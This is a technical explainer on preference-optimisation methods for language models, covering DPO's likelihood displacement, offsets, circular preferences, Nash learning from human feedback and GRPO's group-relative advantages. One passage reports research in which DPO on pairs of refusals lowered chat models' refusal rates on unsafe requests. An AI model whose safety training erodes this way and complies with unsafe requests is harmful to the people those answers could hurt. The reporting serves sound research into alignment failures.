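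When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it, which can make the policy much worse, as in the airport example. Suppose the dataset compares only the second response (the right bus) with the third (the right bus and an invented timetable), and never includes the first, which declines to answer. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.036 and 0.064 has the same ratio between the second and third responses, and therefore the same DPO loss, but it declines to answer 90% of the time. The penalised objective is much higher for the optimal policy (1.03) than for this one (−0.22).

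DPO and the penalised objective share an optimum in theory, but the theory assumes comparisons that link all possible responses to a prompt. Real datasets contain only two or a few of the astronomical number of possible responses. PPO measures drift on the policy's own responses, so its penalty covers new responses when the policy starts producing them. DPO never samples from the policy, and its loss contains no term for responses outside the dataset.

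### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In 2024, several research groups noticed that in practice DPO training often makes the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one, even as the gap between the two widens as intended. Pal and colleagues were among the first to report this, and suggested that the effect came from pairs of responses that differ by only a few edits.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and reproduces it in close to the simplest possible setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. The researchers briefly trained three models to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. They repeated each experiment with ten different prompts. The table gives some of the largest average falls during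 training.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" and variants, also "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", also variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", also variants of "sure" |

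The fall in the third row is harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing "yes". In the first row, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

Training on a single pair may not make the chosen response more likely, because responses in a neural network share parameters. If each response had its own adjustable parameter, the chosen response would always become more likely. The network scores each token by comparing its final internal state with a vector it stores for that token, and DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two vectors are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the difference can point in an unexpected direction.

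For instance, the tokens might lie on a line from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, which points toward "Yes". If "No" starts with a probability of 0.85, "Yes" with 0.10 and "Never" with 0.05, a small step changes their log-probabilities in proportion to −0.15, +1.85 and −1.15. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but both become less likely and only "Yes" becomes more likely.

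For longer responses, Razin and colleagues computed a similarity score from the network's internal states at each position in the two texts. They sorted pairs from two public preference datasets by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The more similar the two responses in a pair were, the more probability the chosen one lost, and in the least similar groups the chosen responses became more likely. The number of edits separating two responses, a measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the drop in probability. The drop therefore depends on how similarly the model represents the two texts, and their wording is a poor guide to that.

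Razin and colleagues also tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two responses from each model to every unsafe request in a set. They labelled refusals as better than responses that complied, and used a reward model to break ties. Then they trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

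For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals, so the "No" and "Never" problem occurred with whole answers. Training lowered the probability of one refusal and, because the two were so similar, lowered the probability of the other too, which shifted probability to compliant answers.

Later work suggests that the falls in the probability of chosen responses are persistent. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found them on held-out test prompts as well as on the training data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. A modified loss, which in effect raises β for a chosen response as it becomes less likely, reduced that share to 4.21%.

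### Why some falls are expected

A falling likelihood doesn't by itself show that training has gone wrong. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, had already argued that it should happen under the usual recipe. Take the log-ratio and average it over responses drawn from the *reference model*:

average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This divergence is measured from the reference model to the policy, the reverse of the direction in the penalty, but it is also never negative. Once the policy differs from the reference model, the reference model's typical responses must therefore have become less likely on average. Engineers often train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses in the preference dataset. The chosen responses are then roughly the reference model's typical responses, so their average log-probability has to fall.

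The airport example behaves this way even at the exact optimum. The second response beats the first in most comparisons, but at β = 1 its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29 because the third response gains so much. The average log-ratio under the reference model is −0.33.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries. The implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell when they trained the model to imitate summaries before running DPO, but those of the chosen summaries stayed above zero when they skipped the imitation stage. They don't report the quality of the summaries alongside these rewards. However, the dialogue model in the original DPO paper probably improved while the implicit rewards of its chosen responses fell, since its reference model had learned from chosen responses alone, and GPT-4 still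 preferred the dialogue model's answers to the chosen ones in the test set.

This argument explains why the probability of the chosen responses falls, but it doesn't limit how far it falls or determine where the lost probability goes. Llama's move from "Yes" to "yes" and OLMo's move from "No" to "Yes" differ in where it goes. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that favouring responses outside the data could lead to over-fitting, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless, given how well DPO has done on general benchmarks. The two papers are compatible, and together they suggest checking what the policy now generates, since the chosen responses' likelihood alone can't show whether the displacement is harmful.

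### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest remedy is to reward the chosen response for being likely:

new loss = DPO loss − λ · log π(y_c|x),

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. The two policies with a loss of 0.598 no longer tie, because the chosen response's log-probability is 5 lower in the second, which adds 5λ to its loss. The extra term is the ordinary loss for imitating text, and it makes part of the update absolute, since its push on the chosen response doesn't depend on the rejected one.

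In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals. When Razin and colleagues instead filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, the refusal rate rose further than it did with the extra term. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate began to fall again. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a large loss, though in this case most of the discarded pairs were harmful.

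Adding a likelihood term doesn't fix every problem with DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the term kept the implicit reward of chosen responses within about 0.07 of zero, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. The policy learned its preferences almost entirely by making rejected responses less likely, and it still got worse at some tasks outside the training data. The paper also cites Li (2026), who compared 20 DPO variants and found that none beat the original after correcting for multiple comparisons. That should lower expectations for any particular fix, at least on ordinary tasks where displacement is mostly harmless.

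### What a pair leaves out

A preference pair records which response won, but not how much better it was. One pair may contrast a polite answer with an insult, and another may contrast two summaries that differ by a comma, but DPO treats them alike. Many judgements of the same pair would show how strong the preference is, but most datasets have only one judgement per pair.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use additional information about the size of the gap where it exists. Their loss is

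−log σ(implicit reward of y_c − implicit reward of y_r − offset),

and in their main experiments the offset is the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores. If human graders gave two summaries 7 and 4 out of 7, the offset is log 3, or 1.1. At β = 0.1, the chosen summary's log-ratio must then exceed the other's by 11 before the weight in the gradient falls to 0.5, where ordinary DPO starts. If the grades differ by one point, the offset is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's.

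The offset helped most when data were scarce. Amini and colleagues trained a model to write less toxic text, with scores from a toxicity classifier. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the version with an offset cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were close. The results for summaries were weaker. At five sampling temperatures, GPT-4 preferred the offset version's summaries 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 test prompts per temperature, chance could easily produce all but the 62%.

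These offsets depend on absolute scores from a classifier or graders, so the labels are no longer purely relative. But the loss uses only the difference between the scores. Grades of 7 and 5 produce the same offset as grades of 3 and 1, so the offset still doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad.

The refusal experiment shows how this omission can do harm. The judge first gave each response an absolute label, "refused" or "complied". Turning the labels into pairs discarded this information wherever both responses had the same label, and the reward model then had to pick a loser from two acceptable refusals or a winner from two harmful answers. Razin and colleagues trained on each kind of pair separately, and both lowered the refusal rate. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematical reasoning, where answers are right or wrong and being better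 than another answer isn't enough. In its experiments, the implicit reward of correct answers stopped growing late in DPO training, while that of incorrect answers fell sharply.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Like reward models, DPO cannot reproduce preferences that run in a circle, because no set of scores can. A group's preferences can be circular even when each member's are consistent. Suppose a third of the group ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the remaining third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

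Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, some set of scores puts every majority winner above its loser if and only if the majorities contain no such circle. This holds for any way of turning scores into choices, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula wouldn't help.

When preferences are circular, what DPO learns depends on which pairs the dataset contains. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit gives A, B and C the same implicit reward, so fitting the data doesn't require the policy to move from the reference model. If the dataset has only A against B and B against C, the fitted odds are 2 to 1 in each case. Multiplying them gives odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, so DPO predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two thirds prefer C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*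 (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that circular preferences can keep the policy oscillating when training runs in rounds and each round's policy generates the responses for the next. The main proofs concern IPO, a relative of DPO, but the paper also finds similar behaviour in DPO.

It's hard to tell how often this matters. Liu and colleagues show that a circle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three people rank them independently and no response is overwhelmingly more attractive than the others. But a single circle among thousands of responses satisfies the theorem, and real responses include gibberish that everybody ranks last. With three responses, they estimate that about 6% of the possible ways of dividing people among the six rankings produce a circle. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o produced circles in 4.7% of the testable cases when judging long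 answers, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These judgements came from models rather than people, and some of the circles may be noise.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces scores with a preference model, which takes two responses together and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. Because the model doesn't score each response separately, it can represent circular preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

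Without scores, "the best policy" needs a new definition. Munos and colleagues define the win rate of one policy against another as the average preference for its responses when each policy answers the same prompts. They then look for the policy whose win rate against its toughest opponent is as high as possible:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

The solution to this two-player game is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy. The game treats both players alike, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the three-group example, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always answers C. A policy that answers A, B and C a third of the time each wins half its comparisons against any policy. Against a policy that always answers A, it wins half the time when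 it answers A, a third when it answers B and two thirds when it answers C, which averages to a half.

Liu and colleagues show that if one response beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, even if preferences among the rest form a cycle. If there is no such response, the policy spreads its probability over at least three responses.

The equilibrium also changes smoothly when the population changes slightly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3%. A reward model scores one response slightly above the others, and maximising that score without a penalty produces this response every time. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the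 other two, the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to a different response. Whether a mixture is better depends on the use. It seems fair for a question of opinion, but each user still gets an answer drawn at random, which may be the one they like least.

Munos and colleagues point out that win rates and average scores can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1, while another's score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the average score but wins only about 41% of comparisons. Winning by a wide margin raises the win rate little more than winning by a moderate one, so the win rate loses much of the information about gap size that scores contain.

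The full method keeps a KL penalty. Each player pays β times its own policy's divergence from the reference model, and Munos and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. To approach it, their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the policy against an opponent that blends the current policy with the reference model. For a language model, the program draws a response y from the policy and a response y′ from the opponent, and uses

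P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

as the reward in an ordinary policy-gradient update. Here the comparison enters the reward itself, since the same response earns more against a weak opponent than against a strong one. In DPO and RLHF, by contrast, a response's score, implicit or explicit, doesn't depend on the response it meets.

Munos and colleagues tried several versions on the Reddit summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge, and found that the choice of training opponent made a large difference. When the opponent was mostly the current policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference model, the trained policy beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. A policy trained only against itself beat the RLHF policy in 48.9%, and one trained only against the fixed reference model did so in 14.8%. The researchers warn that the 59.8% figure doesn't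 show their method is better than RLHF, because one method used a learned preference model and the other a learned reward model, and they had not tuned either method carefully.

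## Group Relative Policy Optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is closer to RLHF than DPO is. It samples responses from the policy and scores each one, but it doesn't use PPO's learned baseline, the value network (also called a critic). DeepSeek researchers introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on language models that solve mathematics problems. GRPO has become a standard way to train models to reason. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), recent reasoning models and tool-using agents are trained without a value network.

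### Replacing the value network

PPO's value network predicts, at every token of a response, the reward the finished response will earn. DeepSeekMath raises two objections to this network. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the finished response, and the network has to learn accurate predictions for every token from that one score.

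GRPO gets its baseline by answering the same prompt several times and averaging the rewards. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of prompts and samples G responses to each from the current policy.
2. A reward model or an automatic check gives each response a reward, r_i.
3. The program computes each response's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / std. The mean and the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) cover the G rewards for that prompt.
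4. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage.
5. The optimiser makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

Step 5 borrows PPO's limit on the size of an update. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The optimiser maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

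averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the G responses. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% earns nothing further, and neither does lowering a bad token's probability by more than 20%. GRPO also has a KL penalty, which sits in the loss instead of the reward.

The DeepSeek researchers drew questions from a pool of about 144,000 and sampled 64 responses to each. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH problems. It beat the starting model on every benchmark they tried, which shows that GRPO works but not how it compares with PPO.

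Despite its name, GRPO uses absolute rewards. A checker gives a right answer 1 regardless of the other answers, and the answers are compared only at step 3, in the update. The DeepSeek researchers remark that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Those comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, and subtracting the group's mean removes that level. A value network would have to learn it for each prompt.

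### Four answers to one question

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's advantage is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so the advantages are again 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. One good answer that barely beats three other good ones therefore gets the same advantage as one right answer among three failures. This can be a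 weakness with a reward model, because even if the gap of 0.1 is only the reward model's error, GRPO magnifies it as much as if it were a real difference in quality.

When rewards are right-or-wrong, a group's advantages depend only on how many of its answers are right. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives the advantage as √((1 − q)/q) for a right answer and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a wrong one, where q is the share of answers in the group that are right. For a group of four, the advantages are as follows:

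| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none in the group |

A rare success gets a strong push upward, and a rare failure an equally strong push downward.

### Silent groups

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt affects the update only through the KL penalty. A group of four right answers therefore has the same effect as a group of four wrong ones, even though the rewards are all 1 in the first group and all 0 in the second. PPO would treat the two groups differently because it compares rewards with a value network's prediction. If the network had predicted a reward of 0.6 for the question, PPO would make the four wrong answers less likely, with an advantage of −0.6 each, and the four right ones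 more likely, with an advantage of +0.4 each.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and the G answers are independent, the chance of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For a group of four, the chance that all answers get the same reward is 12.5% when p is 0.5 and 32% when p is 0.25. Larger groups reduce this chance, but only slowly on hard questions. With eight answers and p at 0.05, 66% of groups still have identical rewards, so their advantages are all zero.

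Bay and Yearick estimated how often this happens across a real spread of difficulty using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Their formula gives a silent share of 59% for groups of four, 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and for these the estimated silent share is 100% at any group size. In a simulation of training that started from the same spread of difficulty, the silent share rose toward 100% as the policy mastered more questions.

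Developers have tried to avoid wasting samples on groups whose answers all get the same reward. A variant called DAPO discards these groups and samples others until the batch is full, which required 3.5 times as much sampling in Bay and Yearick's simulation. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) instead varies the number of answers by question, because a fixed eight can be too few to get one right answer to a hard question and more than an easy question needs.

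### Subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation

Step 3 combines two operations with different effects. Subtracting the group's mean is nearly harmless. Bay and Yearick prove that it multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G compared with subtracting the mean of only the other responses' rewards, and a larger step size offsets that.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximises. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average reward on a prompt is p, so without the division the average update follows ∇p. In a large group the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). With the division, the update therefore follows

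∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 · arcsin(√p)).

GRPO with large groups therefore maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) over prompts, rather than the average of p. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for any kind of reward, the large-group reward term equals the new policy's gain in expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the reward under the sampling policy.

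The same improvement counts differently under the two objectives. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.020 to 2 · arcsin(√p), while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02, or from 0.98 to 0.99, adds 0.083, about four times as much. Both objectives are highest when the policy always answers every question correctly, but when it can't, they can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy solves two questions 100% and 40% of the time, and another solves them 72% and 70% of the time. The second has the higher average accuracy, 71% against 70%, but the first has the higher average of 2 · arcsin(√p), 2.26 against 2.00, so it scores higher under GRPO's objective.

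### The case against dividing

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of the training method behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, calls this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. Its remedy, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

The bias doesn't mean that GRPO learns most from the extremes. For a group with some right and some wrong answers, Bay and Yearick prove that, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update is exactly

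std · (average of ∇log π(y|x) over right answers − average of ∇log π(y|x) over wrong answers).

In Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is the square of the standard deviation instead. Both multipliers are largest when the group splits evenly between right and wrong answers. If one answer in twenty is right, GRPO's multiplier is 44% of its value for an even split, and Dr. GRPO's is 19%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore gives lopsided groups more weight relative to evenly split ones.

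Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. GRPO averages over a response's tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of −0.58 gets a weight of −0.00058 per token, a tenth of what a 100-token answer with the same advantage gets. The policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for wrong answers by making them longer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined.

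In its main comparison, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on MATH questions under each method. With GRPO, responses kept growing even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited their length, made wrong answers much shorter and preserved accuracy. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, and the reported benefit, shorter answers, is what removing the division by length should produce. The experiment is therefore good evidence against dividing by length but provides little evidence about dividing by the standard deviation.

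### The case for dividing

Dividing by the standard deviation helps keep hard questions from being neglected, because raising a question's success rate from 1% to 2% then counts for more than raising it from 50% to 51%. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math the division increases the share of the total update that comes from questions solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With very large groups, the share rises from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with groups of eight, it rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because in so many groups at the extremes every answer gets the same reward and the group adds nothing to the update.

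In that simulation, the quarter of questions that started out hardest reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But the simulation had no language model. Each of its 6,000 questions had its own one-parameter policy, so progress on one question could not affect another. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards also never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it makes GRPO's steps at least twice as long at the same learning rate. Some of the lead may therefore come from speed alone. Bay and Yearick call the division a modelling choice, and say the choice depends on whether one cares more about raw accuracy or about hard questions.

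### Groups of two

When a group has two responses with unequal rewards, the mean is halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half their difference. The better response therefore always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of how far apart the rewards are.

For such groups, Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's reward term becomes a pairwise preference, the chance that the new policy's response beats one from the old policy minus the chance that it loses. When there are no ties, Nash learning from human feedback optimises the same quantity, apart from constants. GRPO can thus start with absolute scores and end up maximising a win rate, in which a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

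With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of two, the standard deviation is 0.5 whenever the two rewards differ, so dividing by it is the same as doubling the step size. A right answer gets +1 when its partner is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1 − p. A wrong answer averages −p. These are the advantages for plain accuracy, so the arcsine no longer appears in the objective. In a group of three, the standard deviation is also constant, at 0.471, whenever the rewards differ. With binary rewards, the choice to divide by the standard deviation therefore matters only for groups of four or more.

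### How far GRPO resembles DPO

For one right and one wrong answer, the two methods' updates look much alike:

GRPO: 1/2 · [∇log π(right answer) − ∇log π(wrong answer)]

DPO: β · w · [∇log π(chosen response) − ∇log π(rejected response)].

The resemblance extends to larger groups. Li and colleagues rewrite GRPO's objective as a sum over every pair of one right and one wrong answer. A group with three right answers and five wrong ones contains 15 such pairs, all weighted equally. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group's value comes more from this contrast than from an accurate baseline. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument to train tool-using agents with a DPO loss, pairing the best and worst of several attempts at each task.

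The subtitle is an overstatement, because the two methods weight their pairs differently. DPO's w shrinks as the policy's log-ratio for the preferred response rises relative to that for the rejected one, so β and the reference model determine when a pair stops having much effect. GRPO's weight depends only on the proportion of correct responses in the group, and apart from the KL penalty, training keeps pushing the policy until it answers the question correctly every time.

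GRPO also samples new responses in every round, while DPO usually works from a fixed dataset. Razin and colleagues found that using DPO to train a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could raise the probability of "Yes", and nothing in the dataset corrected this. Under GRPO, the unwanted answer would start to appear in the samples, and a checker would mark it wrong. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* suggests that fresh samples matter. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to imitate its own correct solutions, sampled either from the original model or from the current one. The two versions performed similarly early on, but the one with fresh samples was much better by the end.

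The absolute reward also determines which pairs GRPO uses. Two correct answers get the same advantage, so GRPO never treats one as worse than the other. DPO had to treat one response in each pair as worse in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where many pairs consisted of two acceptable refusals, and the refusal rate fell.

Positive and negative advantages both contribute to GRPO's results. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with versions that lacked parts of it, training three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems with groups of eight responses. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, averaged 19.8% on five English mathematics benchmarks before training and 25.6% after GRPO. With all negative advantages set to zero, it averaged 17.0% after training, which was worse than before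 training. The two larger models lost only 1.6 and 0.3 points. In a version without clipping, replacing the group-relative advantages with raw rewards lowered the three models' averages by 1.2 to 7.4 points. Raw rewards are never negative here, so this result is consistent with the usual reason for having a baseline, but it doesn't separate the effect of subtracting the mean from that of dividing by the standard deviation.

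### Two answers against sixteen

If the contrast between answers matters most, two answers per question might be enough. On the usual view of GRPO, groups of two should work badly because a baseline estimated from two answers is very noisy. Wu and colleagues trained three models on two sets of mathematics questions, using groups of 2 and groups of 16. They tested each on five benchmarks, with 32 attempts at every problem. The accuracies below are averages over the five benchmarks.

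| Model and training questions | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Training time, 2 against 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 hours |
| Qwen-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 hours |
| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 hours |
| Qwen-1.5B, DAPO-Math-Sub | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 hours |
| Qwen-7B, DAPO-Math-Sub | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 hours |

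The paper reports that groups of 2 kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could already do before training. Groups of 2 still kept about 94% of the improvement over the untrained models in the table, and about 85% for DS-1.5B.

Whatever the value of p, at least half of all groups of two give no training signal because both answers get the same reward. At p = 0.9, the share is 82%. To make up for this, Wu and colleagues also tried replacing these pairs with new ones. In a longer run on MATH, this version overtook groups of 16 and took less time.

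They argue that small groups needn't neglect hard questions either, because eight groups of two, spread over training, are at least as likely to include a right answer as one group of sixteen, and more likely if the policy improves in between. This holds when the number of samples is equal, but in the experiment the groups of 2 had an eighth as many. At a 5% success rate, two attempts at a question produce at least one right answer 10% of the time, compared with 56% for sixteen attempts.

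*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) found that GRPO did improve with larger groups, mainly because fewer groups had identical rewards for every answer, which leaves no training signal. The two findings are compatible. Extra answers to one question give some of these groups a signal, but when sampling uses most of the compute, it may be better to sample answers to other questions instead. Wu and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong mathematics rewards in their main experiment, with smaller tests on geometry and code, and left continuous rewards to future work. With continuous rewards, a group of two would discard the size of the difference between its two rewards.

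### A bias in the groups that remain

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong produce no update, but they also affect the advantages in the groups that do. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the groups that contain both right and wrong answers, mostly without dividing by the standard deviation.

If the policy gets a question right 10% of the time, a right answer's true advantage is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With groups of eight, about 43% of groups contain no right answer and drop out. The remaining groups have mean rewards of at least 0.125, averaging 0.176. The baseline is therefore too high, and a right answer's advantage averages 0.79 instead of 0.9. On easy questions the baseline is too low, so wrong answers get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias for very hard and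 very easy questions.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the average error is zero over all groups, including silent ones. In the example, the 0.79 is seven eighths of 0.9, which matches the factor (G − 1)/G from subtracting the mean. A wrong answer gets −0.17 on average in the mixed groups, which is further from zero than its true −0.1, and 0 in the silent ones. The average over all groups is −0.0875, also seven eighths of the true value. The finding therefore doesn't show that the average update points the wrong way.

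Yang and colleagues' correction keeps a running estimate of the policy's ability and uses it to give more weight to hard questions and less to easy ones. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may have come from weighting hard questions more heavily, whether or not doing so cancels a bias. If so, the result also supports part of the case for dividing by the standard deviation.

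### When a value network does better

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a solution goes wrong at the last step, the update lowers the probability of the correct early steps along with the mistake. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) therefore argues for reconsidering value networks, which can give different tokens different advantages. It acknowledges that PPO's usual value networks do this noisily, and that accurate ones are difficult and expensive to train for large language models. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in long tasks, GRPO's baseline reflects the chance of success at the start and becomes outdated as the agent makes progress or gets stuck.

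A value network can learn a good deal about which solutions are right. *Unlocking the Critic* froze the value network from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics and used its calibrated predictions as the only reward for further training. When the researchers converted these predictions into right-or-wrong verdicts, the policy did as well as one trained by PPO with the true answers, for solutions of up to 5,120 tokens.

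Value networks have a clear advantage outside language. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri et al., 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and other methods without value networks on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated body run. PPO did much better on every task except pole balancing, which had the shortest episodes. The experiments differed from language-model training in two ways that disadvantage GRPO. The policies were trained from scratch, and each group consisted of episodes that happened to run in parallel, rather than responses to the same prompt.

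*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of PPO and GRPO. It covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, on control tasks, short mathematics problems and long computer tasks in a terminal. Both methods used the same policy objective. PPO generally did better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO matched versions of PPO that relied lightly on the value network's predictions, and often outperformed versions that relied heavily on those predictions in place of the rewards that followed. On longer and more complex tasks, where each extra attempt takes the most compute, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up.

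## Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, which learns from single scores

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) learns from a fixed dataset in which each response has its own score. DPO can also learn from a fixed dataset, but it needs pairs of responses. GRPO learns from absolute rewards, as QRPO does, but the policy has to keep generating new responses throughout training. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) introduced QRPO in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* and argued that training on pairs wastes much of the information in a score.

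### The case against pairs

A pair doesn't show how much better the chosen response was or whether either response was good. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) points out that the gap in quality can vary widely from pair to pair, even when the same two models wrote all the responses.

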